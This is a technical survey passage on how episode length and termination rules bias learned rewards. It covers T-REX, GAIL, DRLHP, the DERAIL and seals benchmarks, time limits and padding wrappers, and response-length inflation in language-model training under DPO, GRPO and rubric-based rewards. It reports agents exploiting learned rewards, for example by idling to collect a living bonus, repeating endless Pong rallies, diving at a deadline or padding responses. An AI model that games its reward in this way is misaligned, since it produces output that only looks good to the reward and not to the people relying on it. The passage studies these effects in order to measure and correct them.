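Rewards extrapolated from an improving agent can have the same survival bias. T-REX's Atari agents received the sigmoid of a network's score as their reward, which is always positive and has the same form as Wang and Li's $D$, and they received nothing after termination. The training data is another source of bias, because episode length and quality change together in the ranking. A network trained on whole episodes can therefore learn a living bonus even if the reward formula allows both positive and negative values.

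Expert demonstrations don't produce this confusion in the same way, because the discriminator isn't trained to rank one demonstration above another. The discriminator also keeps training as the agent changes, so if the agent survives by doing something the expert never does, its reward will usually fall. T-REX fits its reward once and doesn't update it, however long the new agent idles.

The two sources of bias need different fixes. Without the sigmoid, the reward would no longer be guaranteed to be positive, but the ranking would not change. Even a reward for the absorbing state, if learned from rankings, would still link length to quality, because the worse episodes would reach that state sooner. Ranking episodes of equal length could remove that link but still produce a reward function that gives the new agent a positive reward for every step it survives.

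## Benchmarks and corrections that control for episode length

If every episode lasts the same number of steps, both in reward learning and in the agent's later training, a living bonus can't reproduce the ranking or change what the agent does. The imitation library's documentation recommends testing reward learners only in fixed-horizon tasks. The main reason is that when the termination rule already describes the task, as in the pole and hill examples, a learner needs to get only the sign of the reward right.

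Variable horizons also distort comparisons between algorithms. If one algorithm tends to assign positive rewards and another negative ones, the first will look better on the pole-balancing task and the second on the hill-climbing task, even if neither has learned anything from its data. The maintainers add that learning a reward for the absorbing state corrects this bias but leaves the information in the termination rule, so every algorithm can exploit it equally well.

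By default, the library enforces this advice by stopping with an error if a user trains any of three methods in a variable-horizon task: AIRL, GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning) or DRLHP, which learns a reward from comparisons between short clips. Behavioural cloning and DAgger (in which an expert labels the states that the learner visits) are exempt because they learn from single steps.

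Users can switch the check off, and the maintainers list three good reasons to do so: studying the bias itself, testing that the code still runs, and working on a task whose termination rule is trivial compared with the behaviour. An example of such a task is a robot that has to solve a Rubik's cube in an episode that ends if it falls over. Even then, the maintainers want researchers to disclose the termination rule prominently. The library's paper, *imitation* (2022), also warns against variable horizons.

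As a precedent, the maintainers cite *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which introduced DRLHP. Christiano and colleagues noticed that termination rules give away information about a task even when the agent can't see the reward, so they removed all variable-length episodes. In the robot tasks, they replaced early termination with a penalty for leaving the permitted range, and the agent had to infer this penalty from the comparisons. The Atari games still restarted after the last life, but the agent received no signal of this, so it saw one continuous episode.

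Information about survival now came from the labels. When a program supplied the comparisons, it counted the end of a game as a penalty in every game except Pong. On Ant, people gave more useful feedback than the program, apparently because Christiano and colleagues had asked them to prefer robots that stood upright.

Hiding the ends of episodes doesn't stop an agent from dragging out a game. In one experiment, Christiano and colleagues trained the reward only on comparisons from the beginning of training. The resulting Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and repeated the same rally endlessly. The learned reward had captured only part of the game. A constant reward can't explain the endless rallies, since play was continuous.

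### When the task really does end

Many real tasks end early. In the AI Stack Exchange thread *why could there be information leak*, a user wrote in 2022 that episodes in their project could finish well before any limit they might impose. The reply suggested padding the episodes to a common length. But if the finished agent will face the same endings, the termination rule is legitimate information, and ignoring it would be wasteful. Early termination also speeds up training, as the imitation library's maintainers acknowledge, because the agent doesn't spend thousands of steps in a situation whose outcome is settled.

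Whether to remove the termination rule depends on the purpose of the experiment. An experimenter who just needs a walking robot can use every available hint, including the rule. But a test of whether an algorithm recovered a goal from demonstrations has to rule out the possibility that the termination rule accounts for most of the robot's success. Removing the rule also matters if the reward will later train a robot that can get up after a fall, because that training won't include the rule, which had supplied half of the task.

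*Reward Leakage in Imitation Learning* (Dsouza, 2022) gives an example of how much a termination rule can contribute to learning. Dsouza removed the part of GAIL's training loss that uses the expert's demonstrations, leaving a discriminator that gave roughly the same negative reward for every image. In several mazes where reaching the goal was the only way to end an episode early, agents trained on this reward learned quickly, while agents with access to the demonstrations failed. The evidence is limited to three seeds, and several constant rewards didn't work, so the details of training evidently matter too.

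The same uninformative reward failed in Lava Gap, where an episode ends if the agent reaches the goal or touches lava. Jena and colleagues chose some of their grid worlds for these different endings, because an agent may succeed just by having the right bias if a task can end in only one way. A benchmark can therefore keep its natural endings and still be informative, as long as some are good and others bad. This avoids a problem that Dsouza points out in fixed-horizon tasks, where it may be unclear what an agent should do after reaching the goal.

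### A pair of tasks with opposite answers

*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) is a benchmark of very small tasks, each designed to expose one kind of fault. Two of them, EarlyTerm+ and EarlyTerm−, have variable horizons and differ only in the sign of the reward. The agent can alternate between two states for up to 10 steps, or leave the second state for a terminal one. Every step earns +1 in EarlyTerm+ and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so the agent should continue as long as possible in EarlyTerm+ and stop as soon as possible in EarlyTerm−.

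Freire and colleagues scale the scores so that random actions get 0 and the expert gets 1. This table gives calculated scores for three simple policies, assuming that each episode starts in the first state.

| Policy | Expected length | EarlyTerm+: return, score | EarlyTerm−: return, score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops as soon as possible | 2 | 2, −0.31 | −2, 1 |
| Acts at random | 3.875 | 3.875, 0 | −3.875, 0 |
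| Never stops | 10 | 10, 1 | −10, −3.27 |

A policy that ignores the demonstrations can get a perfect score on one task, but it then does worse than random on the other. (Freire and colleagues cut off scores below −1 so that EarlyTerm− wouldn't dwarf the other tasks.)

They trained each algorithm 15 times, for 500,000 steps each time. The three versions of GAIL came from different public code libraries.

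| Algorithm | EarlyTerm+ | EarlyTerm− |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL, from imitation | Expert level | Worse than random |
| GAIL, from Stable Baselines | Expert level | Worse than random |
| GAIL, from Justin Fu's code | Worse than random | Expert level |
| DRLHP | Between random and expert, depending on the run | Between random and expert, depending on the run |

All three implementations follow the same published method, but researchers who tested them only on EarlyTerm+ would conclude that Fu's was broken and the other two worked perfectly. Testing only on EarlyTerm− would lead them to the opposite conclusion.

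DRLHP's results confirm the earlier algebra about equal-length snippets. Its comparisons come from the true reward, which is the same at every step, so two segments of equal length always tie. Freire and colleagues explain that the network therefore keeps its random initial reward throughout training, and chance determines whether the agent learns to continue or to stop.

As tests of reward extrapolation, EarlyTerm+ and EarlyTerm− can detect an algorithm that is always biased in the same direction, but not one that learns a constant reward when it should have learned something else. If T-REX ranks whole episodes from an improving agent, the episodes get longer in EarlyTerm+ and shorter in EarlyTerm−, so a constant fitted to the ranking has the right sign in both tasks and passes both tests. A constant is correct here because the true reward is constant. Detecting the error would require a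 task where a constant is wrong, such as the pole with a shuttling cart.

### Time limits and true termination

A fixed horizon is a time limit, and agents often handle time limits wrongly. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes tasks with a real deadline from tasks in which the experimenter stops episodes only for convenience.

If the deadline is part of the task, the agent's input needs to include the time left. In one of Pardo and colleagues' examples, an agent can stay where it is for no reward or jump for a reward of 1, after which it loses 1 at every step. The best plan is to jump at the last moment, but an agent without the time left in its input can't learn this and does best by never jumping.

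If the limit is only a convenience, it tells the agent nothing about what would have happened next. The agent should then estimate the value of the state where the episode stopped and count it. For a step that earns $r$ and leads to state $s'$ with estimated value $\hat v(s')$, the training target is

$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{at true termination} \\ r + \gamma\,\hat v(s') & \text{otherwise, including at a time limit} \end{cases}$$

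On the pole task with a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that never drops the pole should value every state at 100. If it treats the time limit as termination, the target for the last step is 1 instead. The pole may look the same at step 50 and step 500, so the agent receives conflicting targets for one state and learns a value between them.

Counting the value of the last state made a large difference. Pardo and colleagues trained a Hopper agent this way on episodes of only 200 steps, and it learned to hop for at least a million steps. When they instead treated 300 steps as a real deadline and told the agent how much time remained, it learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out. A third agent, trained without this information or discounting, sometimes stayed in place and collected Hopper's survival bonus.

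Time limits also affect rankings. A pole episode that stops at 500 steps might have lasted 5,000, so two checkpoints that tie at the limit may differ greatly in skill. Diving at the deadline could cause more trouble, because if only the later checkpoints have learned to dive, images of a falling robot will appear near the end of the highest-ranked trajectories, and a reward network could learn to reward falling. Pardo and colleagues didn't study reward learning, so this is only a prediction from the earlier argument about late states.

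### Three ways to fix the horizon

The most developed set of fixed-horizon tasks is seals, which Gleave, Freire and colleagues (2020) describe in *seals User Guide*. It contains the DERAIL tasks and standard benchmarks "renovated" to remove side channels such as episode boundaries and visible scores. The seals *Suite of Environments for Algorithms that Learn Specifications* lists both Atari games and simulated robots among the renovated benchmarks.

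The renovated task keeps running after a fall for some robots. For tasks that can't continue naturally, seals' *Utilities* offers two *wrappers*, pieces of code that sit between the agent and the task. One adds an absorbing state after termination, in which the agent's actions have no effect, the reward is fixed (zero by default) and the last observation repeats unless the user specifies another. The other restarts the task immediately and hides that an episode ended.

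Padding with an absorbing state changes the algebra of the ranking in a simple way. Suppose a reward function gives $c$ at each step while the episode is running and $a$ at each step afterwards. An episode that terminates after $T$ steps, padded to a horizon of $H$, has a return of

$$cT + a(H - T) = aH + (c - a)T$$

The term $aH$ is the same for every trajectory, so it cancels when two trajectories are compared. The difference between trajectories $j$ and $i$ is

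$$(c - a)(T_j - T_i)$$

Adding the same number to $c$ and $a$ doesn't change the ranking, so the arbitrary offset that caused problems with variable horizons no longer matters. But episode length can still explain the ranking through $c - a$. This table applies three rewards to the invented pole episodes from the first example, padded to 500 steps.

| Episode length | $c = 1$, $a = 0$ | $c = 0$, $a = -1$ | $c = -2$, $a = -3$ |
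|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | −480 | −1,480 |
| 60 | 60 | −440 | −1,440 |
| 200 | 200 | −300 | −1,300 |
| 500 | 500 | 0 | −1,000 |

The differences between rows are the same in every column, so all three rewards give the ranking the same probability. They also give an agent the same incentive to keep the pole up if it trains in the padded task. Padding only the demonstrations can fail. If someone learns the third reward from padded trajectories and then trains an agent in the ordinary task, the agent loses 2 points per step and nothing after termination, so it should drop the pole at once.

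With padding, a reward formula that is always positive also no longer has to favour survival. On the hill, the formula could give 0.2 per step during the episode and 0.9 per step after the car reaches the flag. Both are positive, but $c - a$ is −0.7, so the agent earns more by finishing quickly.

Padding fixes the sign problem, but length and quality remain confounded. For the robot that always runs at 0.05 metres per step and improves only by falling later, the difference in return between two padded episodes is $(0.05w + c - a)(T_j - T_i)$, so the ranking still can't separate a reward for distance from a reward for staying upright.

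Padding can even add a clue about episode length when the reward learner compares snippets. If a 60-step pole episode is padded to 500 steps, a random 50-step snippet from it is all padding about 87% of the time, whereas a snippet from a full 500-step episode never contains any. The network can rank most pairs of snippets from these two episodes by checking whether the pole has already fallen. The snippets now carry information about the value of survival, but that information still comes from a ranking in which longer episodes were better.

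Automatic restarts have a similar weakness. They give every recording $H$ steps, so a constant reward gives all recordings the same return. But a weak agent restarts more often, and a network can learn to penalise restarts. *Don't override terminal observation when using AutoResetWrapper* (PavelCz, 2022), a discussion of changes to the wrapper, notes that the sudden jump to a starting state could leak information to a reward model. It proposes adding a zero-reward step between episodes, so that this step would carry no meaningful information about the task's reward.

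A reviewer objected that a reward of zero for the extra step might not suit every reward function, and the two agreed to let users choose the value. Zero happens to give the right incentive in the pole and car tasks. With $N$ restarts in $H$ steps, the pole agent earns $H - N$ and should avoid falling, while the car earns $-H + N$ and should reach the flag as often as possible. Without the extra step, the pole agent would earn +1 and the car −1 at every step, so all policies in each task would have the same return.

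Pardo and colleagues' distinction also matters for the padding wrapper. According to commit notes on GitHub, the wrapper now puts both terminated and truncated episodes into an absorbing state. This is harmless if the horizon equals the time limit, because truncated episodes have no steps left to pad. With a longer horizon, a pole that was still upright at the limit would enter the absorbing state just as a fallen pole does. The two cases could still be distinguished by the repeated final image, but not if every ending used the same blank image.

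### What other corrections remove, and what they cost

Other corrections work on the comparisons or on the reward, and each leaves part of the problem in place.

| Correction | What it removes | What can remain | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding to a fixed horizon | The arbitrary offset | Length as an explanation, through $c - a$ | The agent must train with the same padding |
| Length-matched pairs | Length as an explanation of the labels | An undetermined constant; signs of elapsed time | Fewer usable pairs |
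| Average reward per step | The constant's effect on comparisons | Signs of elapsed time | Real value of survival or speed |
| Centring the reward | The average gain from an extra step | Confounding in the ranking | Can change the task |
| Adding long bad and short good trajectories | Length as a reliable predictor | Failures that nobody has added | Someone must find or produce the recordings |

Length-matched pairs are the most direct way to stop length from explaining the labels. Whole episodes of similar length may be rare when an agent is improving quickly, so researchers usually cut segments and have to choose their length. *SP3O* (2026), a method for training agents directly on preferences between segments, analyzes this choice. If a judge can watch $N$ steps in total, pairs of $L$-step segments give $N/(2L)$ comparisons. For example, 10,000 steps give 100 pairs of 50-step segments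 but only 10 pairs of 500-step segments. With short segments, the judge has to guess what happens afterwards, while long segments give fewer and noisier comparisons.

Experiments also suggest that segment length matters. When Knox and colleagues varied it under the partial return model, the rank correlation between length and the learned reward's performance was 0.80 with perfect labels and 0.51 with noisy ones. Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips were more useful per clip but less useful per frame.

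Averaging the reward over steps ensures that adding a constant to every step's reward changes each trajectory's score by the same amount. *SeekJudge* (2026), a reward system for agents that operate computers, averages its step scores so that a longer attempt doesn't earn more merely by taking more steps. This makes sense when extra steps have no value. In the pole and hill tasks, however, the true reward has the same average in every episode, so the averaged reward couldn't explain the ranking.

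Averaging reward per step can also reverse a correct ranking. Suppose the task is to get as many points as possible, and one attempt earns 6 points in 4 steps while another earns 10 in 12 steps. The second attempt is better, but it averages 0.83 points per step compared with 1.5 for the first. Averaging does not remove the advantage of longer episodes when the reward at each step rises with elapsed time. If step $t$ earns $t$ points, counting from zero, the average over $T$ steps is $(T-1)/2$, which increases with $T$.

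*Centring* subtracts the mean reward per step from every step. *ProRL* (2026) uses it for systems that recommend a sequence of items, where positive step rewards had given longer sequences higher returns regardless of quality. After centring, an extra step with average reward adds nothing, so the system has to find better steps to raise its return.

*Reward Centering* (2024) uses the same operation to help agents learn in tasks that never end. In one queueing task with a discount factor of 0.999, centring shrank the typical learned value from 1,434 to 0.51, which makes learning easier without changing the best policy. But the paper excludes episodic tasks from its method. If an agent in a grid world loses 1 point per step until it reaches the goal, centring turns every reward into zero, so all policies become equally good.

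The two attempts above show a milder version of the problem. Together they earn 16 points in 16 steps, a mean of 1 point per step. Subtracting this mean from each step's reward leaves the short attempt with 2 points and the long one with −2, which again reverses their order. An agent that could manage only the long attempt would now prefer to stop immediately.

Centring also requires a choice of mean. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) works out the difference for attempts that score 1 for success and 0 for failure. If a fraction $q$ of attempts succeed and failures last $\Delta$ times as many turns on average, then

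$$\mu_{\text{trajectory}} = q, \qquad \mu_{\text{turn}} = \frac{q}{q + (1-q)\Delta}$$

Averaging over turns to correct for episode length gives longer attempts more weight, so the correction itself depends on length. For example, if half of the attempts succeed and failures are three times as long as successes, the mean success rate is 0.5 over attempts but 0.25 over turns.

Shortening the agent's planning horizon can reduce the effect of a living bonus without removing it. With a discount factor of 0.9, surviving forever on a bonus of 1 per step is worth 10, compared with 100 at 0.99. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu, 2025) found that a horizon shorter than the true one often gives better results when expert data are scarce, because it reduces overfitting by limiting the number of candidate policies. The paper did not study rankings or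 early termination, and a shorter horizon would also make an agent neglect real consequences that come late.

Adding trajectories reduces the confounding in the training data itself. Adding a long, bad episode at the bottom of a ranking of 12 creates 12 new pairs, and ranking by length would put all of them in the wrong order. This is why the idle Breakout episode had so much influence. Adding a short, excellent episode at the top has the same effect, but no such episode exists on the pole task, and on other tasks it may take an expert to produce one, while reward extrapolation is supposed to work without experts.

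A network may also learn to recognise the added recordings but still generally reward longer episodes more. Balancing the data may not remove this bias either. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), reward models for language-model answers kept a length bias even when trained on balanced data.

Combining length-matched pairs with padding seems the most promising approach. The matched pairs teach the network which behaviour is better during an episode, and padding gives termination an explicit value. The pairs can't determine $c - a$, because it cancels when lengths are equal, so a person still has to specify how good or bad it is for an episode to end, either with a single number or with a few comparisons chosen to reveal it. This is more work than inferring the number from a time-ordered ranking, but the number inferred from the ranking may be wrong.

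### Testing a ranking of twelve demonstrations

As an invented example, suppose a partly trained agent provides 12 demonstrations of a game, ranked by training time. They form 66 pairs. The later demonstration is longer in 60 of them and shorter in the other 6.

The easiest test is to measure how well episode length alone predicts the ranking. Here it orders 60 of 66 pairs correctly (91%), so a learned reward with 91% accuracy has done no better than length alone.

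The six remaining pairs, in which the shorter episode ranks higher, are much more informative. Suppose two learned rewards each get 62 pairs right.

| Predictor | Right where length agrees (60 pairs) | Right where length disagrees (6 pairs) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length alone | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Reward A | 60 | 2 | 62 |
| Reward B | 56 | 6 | 62 |

Both rewards have an accuracy of 94%, but reward B ranks all six informative pairs correctly and reward A only two. Reward A could be mostly a living bonus. Reward B must depend on something besides episode length, although it may still contain a living bonus too small to reverse the ranking of any of these six pairs.

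Six discordant pairs are little evidence, and they may be even less if they aren't independent. If they were independent, random guessing would get all six right one time in 64. But one odd episode could produce all six. For example, if the third-worst demonstration is the fourth longest and the others are in the same order by rank and length, that demonstration appears in every discordant pair. A network could then get all six right by giving a low reward to one unusual feature of that game. If the discordant pairs are instead six separate pairs of neighbours with swapped lengths, they involve all 12 demonstrations and the evidence is broader.

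Someone should also watch the six pairs of recordings. A time-ordered ranking labels the later episode as better, but when the later episode is shorter, the agent may have been unlucky, died early and scored badly. The label would then be wrong, and ranking by length would have been correct. If this happened in two of the six pairs, a perfect reward would agree with only four of the labels.

The next step is to record new episodes from the same checkpoints and pair them so that either both have the same length or the shorter one has the better score. No episode should appear in two pairs or in the reward's training data, so that the evidence stays independent. With 20 such pairs, a network that picks at random gets 15 or more right only about 2% of the time. The snippets in each pair should also start at the same timestep, since otherwise the network can still use signs of elapsed time.

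Before training an agent, the tester should run the no-op test on the final version of the reward, along with the opposite test, which uses a policy that ends the episode as fast as possible. Either policy may do well in a particular task, so the tester needs to compare each policy's predicted return with its true score.

Training agents is the test that takes the most compute. It requires at least four sets of runs, with the same algorithm and several seeds each: one on the learned reward, one on +1 per step, one on −1 per step, and one on a reward fitted to shuffled labels. If the agent trained on the learned reward scores no higher than the best of the other three, its score is no evidence that the reward captured anything about the task from the ranking. If it scores higher, the tester should still repeat the runs with a fixed horizon and record episode length and score per step alongside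 the total. An agent whose total rises only because it lasts longer may have learned only to survive.

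## Response length in language-model training

Language models generate text one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a reinforcement learning task in which each response is an episode and each token is a time step. The state is the question plus the response so far, and the action is the next token. The episode terminates when the model produces a special end-of-text token or uses up its token budget, which acts as a time limit. The model controls the length of an episode more directly than a robot does, because it can choose to stop at any step.

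### A reward read off two versions of a model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses in which a judge preferred one to the other. It has no separate reward model. Instead, the change in the model itself defines an *implicit reward*, which Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, write as a scaled log-ratio. For a question $x$ and a response $y$ of $T$ tokens,

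$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \beta\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the trained model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the earlier version it started from, and $\beta$ is a scaling factor. If the log-ratio averages $d$ per token, a response of $T$ tokens has a reward of $\beta d T$, so $\beta d$ acts as a living bonus or penalty, depending on its sign. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $d = 0.05$, a 200-token response has a reward of 1 and a 600-token response has a reward of 3. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the longer one then has an 88% chance of being better.

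The sign of $d$ depends on which model generated the response. If the trained model generated it, the expected log-ratio of the next token is the KL divergence of the trained model from the reference, which is never negative. If the reference model generated it, the expected log-ratio is minus the reverse divergence, which is never positive. The formula therefore tends to reward length in the trained model's responses and penalise it in the reference model's.

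Park and colleagues found little or no correlation between length and implicit reward on responses from the training data, but on responses that the trained model wrote, length explained 30–46% of the variance in reward. They attribute this correlation to exploitation of the reward outside its training data, but some correlation would appear even if the model had learned nothing about length. They also found the correlation in models trained with a length correction, whose responses were much shorter.

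The increase in length was real, however. In a dataset of conversations, the preferred responses averaged 79.6 tokens and the rejected ones 75.7, yet the DPO model wrote responses about twice as long. Park and colleagues' correction adds $\alpha(T_{\text{preferred}} - T_{\text{rejected}})$ to the difference in rewards inside the loss. With $\alpha = 0.01$, a preferred response that is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one starts training with a 73% probability of being preferred, so training on that pair does less to lengthen the model's responses.

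Standard DPO and the corrected version were each trained for two passes through the conversation data. Within the first tenth of a pass, standard DPO nearly doubled its response length and reached its best win rate, as judged by GPT-4. After that, its responses kept getting longer and it moved further from the reference model, but its win rate did not improve. The corrected model improved steadily and finished with a higher win rate at almost half the length. GPT-4 is known to favour long responses, so this bias can't explain the corrected model's higher win rate.

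*Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) uses the implicit reward to rank new responses for a further round of training. The winning responses were on average 1,031 characters longer than the losing ones. With a length penalty, they were on average 21 characters shorter. This removes the overall advantage of length, although length could still determine which response wins in individual pairs.

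*Limite 1B* (2026) uses another correction, replacing the sum of log-ratios with their mean over the response. A constant $d$ then cancels, but the method has the same drawback as averaging a game's reward over steps.

### Training on length alone

*A Long Way to Go* provides the closest counterpart to the live-long baseline. Its experiments started from 7-billion-parameter models and used PPO, first with a reward model trained on preferences and then with a reward based only on length:

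$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{T}{L} - 1\right|$$

Each token adds $1/L$ to the reward until the response reaches the target length $L$, and each later token subtracts the same amount. The targets were 156 tokens for WebGPT (general questions), 250 for Stack (technical questions) and 120 for RLCD (conversations). Language models acting as judges compared each result with the starting model on 500 prompts. Each cell gives average length in tokens, then win rate.

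| Dataset | Starting length | Learned reward | Length only | Length only, free to drift | Longest of eight samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230, 58% | 118, 56% | 167, 53% | 141, 48% |
| Stack | 203 | 257, 58% | 252, 59% | 248, 58% | 249, 57% |
| RLCD | 59 | 94, 63% | 98, 64% | 163, 51% | 117, 52% |

The length-only reward did about as well as the learned reward on all three datasets. But longer text wasn't enough by itself, since on RLCD, picking the longest of eight samples from the starting model gave longer responses and won only 52% of comparisons. Runs without the usual KL penalty for moving away from the starting model produced still longer responses on RLCD, with no clear gain. The paper suggests that the penalty prevents repetitive padding, so the model has to become more descriptive to reach the target length. These models could already write before this training,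 unlike a game agent trained on +1 per step, which starts with no skill.

Like the live-long baseline's scores, these win rates don't show what the learned reward contains. To measure how much of the reward increase was independent of length, the researchers compared rewards before and after training among responses of similar length. On WebGPT, only 2% of the increase remained, compared with 53% on Stack and 27% on RLCD. The WebGPT figure is less certain because few responses from before and after training had similar lengths. It was 15% in a run with a stronger KL penalty, which kept lengths closer.

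The reward models had a much stronger bias toward length than their training data. On WebGPT, humans preferred the longer response in 55.7% of pairs, but the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. Balancing the pairs by length reduced the correlation to −0.13, but it also reduced the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On RLCD, the correlation was still 0.62 after balancing. On Stack, the correlation disappeared. A model trained on the balanced Stack reward wrote shorter responses than the starting model and beat the standard PPO model in 57% of comparisons, so a reward model can learn about quality without relying on length, at least on some data.

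These reward models differ from T-REX in two ways. They learn from judged pairs of responses rather than from a learner's history, so the link between length and quality comes from the judges' tastes and the sampled responses. They also score each response once as a whole, so no per-token constant accumulates, and a preference for length has to be learned from the text.

Length bias is still a problem in recent work. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), training an 8-billion-parameter model against a reward model doubled its average response on a chat benchmark from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. The paper's method, which rescales the rewards, raised the score from 77.2 to 92.8 with responses averaging 1,178 tokens, so a large improvement did not require the extra length.

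*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) shows that the training questions also affect response length. On open-ended prompts, the starting model averaged 668 tokens. After training with a reward model, the average was 400 tokens with mathematical training questions and 729 with conversational ones. The paper also reports win rates adjusted for length and formatting, and concludes that length alone doesn't explain the gains.

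*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a checklist to compute the reward. Average response length rose from 2,086 to 5,778 characters over eight checkpoints. Longer responses met more of the criteria that require something to be present, but length had almost no relationship with meeting criteria that require something to be absent. The paper reports this only as a correlation, but ranking these checkpoints by time would still largely rank them by length.

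### When the training objective favours length

In training for mathematical reasoning, the reward is often 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. It contains no living bonus, yet responses often get longer. Liu and colleagues trace part of this growth to GRPO, a widely used algorithm that samples several responses to each question and compares their rewards. Response $i$ has the *advantage*

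$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

GRPO then divides each response's contribution to training by its length $T_i$, so every token gets a weight of $\hat A_i/T_i$. Suppose two of four responses are correct, which gives advantages of +1 for the correct responses and −1 for the wrong ones. A wrong response of 100 tokens gets −0.01 per token, while one of 1,000 tokens gets −0.001. Per token, training therefore discourages long wrong responses less than short ones and favours short correct responses over long ones.

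Liu and colleagues removed the divisions by length and by the standard deviation from GRPO, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with each version. Responses lengthened under both as rewards rose, but under GRPO they kept lengthening after the improvement in reward had slowed. The modified algorithm limited this growth and produced much shorter wrong responses while maintaining accuracy. Because the two versions differ in two ways, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length. Liu and colleagues also found division by length in five public implementations of PPO, although PPO's mathematical definition doesn't include it.

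The direction of the bias should depend on how often the model is right. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) points out that hard questions produce more wrong responses, so training on them favours longer responses until the model can solve most of them. In *RL in Name Only?* (2025), a related training method produced longer outputs when it used wrong responses as well as correct ones. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), however, argues that correct and wrong responses roughly balance in GRPO and that the bias matters more in a variant called GSPO, where it shortens responses.

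### Useful reasoning or wasted tokens

Longer reasoning can also help a model get the right answer. A model needs tokens to check its work or try a second approach, much as a robot has to stay upright to run. DeepSeek's researchers interpreted the growing responses of R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, this way. The useful length depends on the task. In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026), models trained on the log-probability of a reference answer first shortened their reasoning. On tasks with checkable answers the reasoning later grew back, but on other tasks it fell to about 10 tokens and stayed there. The paper's tentative explanation is that shorter reasoning was associated with higher reward early in training, which would be a termination bias.

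Responses don't always get longer during training. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the median response of two models got shorter. Some early responses were repetitive and used up the token budget before giving an answer, so learning to finish sooner was probably part of the improvement.

One way to separate useful length from waste is to look at questions that the model already answers correctly. *Ring-Zero* (2026), a report on training a trillion-parameter model, found that responses to these questions kept growing. Doubling the token limit from about 16,000 to 32,000 nearly doubled average length but gave only marginal extra reward. Both results suggest waste. *Ring-Zero* attributes the growth to a loss that weights every token equally, which gives longer sequences more credit. But Liu and colleagues derive equal weighting as the unbiased choice, so the cause is unsettled.

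*R²PO* (2026) reports that correct responses stayed at about 212 tokens between an early GRPO checkpoint and a later one, while wrong ones grew from 281 to 295. This fits Liu and colleagues' account, but the test used only 100 questions, and the model can get different questions wrong as training proceeds. A length gap between correct and wrong responses at a single checkpoint is weaker evidence, since hard questions tend to produce both long responses and mistakes. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) makes a more useful comparison by measuring this gap under several training objectives. On one small model, wrong responses were much longer than correct ones under GRPO's averaging.

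### Extrapolating from one checkpoint to the next

The closest language-model work to reward extrapolation from an improving agent is *Learning beyond Teacher*, by Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026). They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning, then trained a fresh copy of the earlier version using the log-ratio of the later version's probabilities to the earlier version's as a reward. Multiplying this reward by $\lambda = 1$ trains the copy to match the later version, while $\lambda > 1$ trains it to go further in the same direction.

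At $\lambda = 1.25$, the copy outperformed the model it learned from. Its average score on four mathematics tests was 48.0, compared with 46.0 for the later version, 15.4 for the earlier version and 46.9 for the later version after 100 more training steps. The advantage shrank to 52.2 against 51.9 when the later version had trained for longer. Responses grew longer as $\lambda$ increased. Accuracy rose with length for $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, but at $\lambda = 1.5$ responses were longer still and performance became unstable or fell. Yang and colleagues suggest that a length bias in the implicit reward may be responsible, but they didn't control for it.

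Like the update rule that Sivakumar and colleagues assume, their method credits each token only with its own immediate reward, so a living bonus has no expected effect. *The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination* (2026) drops a constant from a closely related method for the same reason. But the end-of-text token has its own log-ratio, which can still affect response length.

Suppose the earlier and later versions are identical except that the earlier one stops with probability 1% at each token and the later one with probability 0.5%. Their responses average 100 and 200 tokens. The log-ratio is then about +0.005 for every token that continues the response and −0.69 for stopping. This table gives the average length that each value of $\lambda$ would produce, first if training credits each token only with its own reward and then if it also credits the token with all later rewards.

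| $\lambda$ | Immediate reward only | All later rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 |
| 1.25 | 238 | 267 |
| 1.5 | 283 | 402 |
| 2 | 401 | No limit except the budget |

Ignoring later rewards slows the growth in response length but doesn't prevent it. The extrapolated model treats the change in stopping probability as part of the improvement, whether that change helped to solve problems or came from the training objective. The same could happen with the method in *D²-OPD* (2026), which uses the change in one model during training as a reward for another.

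None of these studies both extrapolates a reward from successive checkpoints and controls for length. Yang and colleagues extrapolate without the control, while the DPO bootstrapping work controls for length but takes its reward from a model trained on judged pairs. A simple experiment would repeat Yang and colleagues' training with $\lambda = 1.25$ for every token except the end-of-text token, which would keep $\lambda = 1$. In the example above, average length would stay at about 200. If accuracy still exceeded the later version's, the gain would not depend on extrapolating the stopping probability. A model could still lengthen a response by choosing words that start another round of checking, so the experiment should also compare accuracy at equal token budgets.
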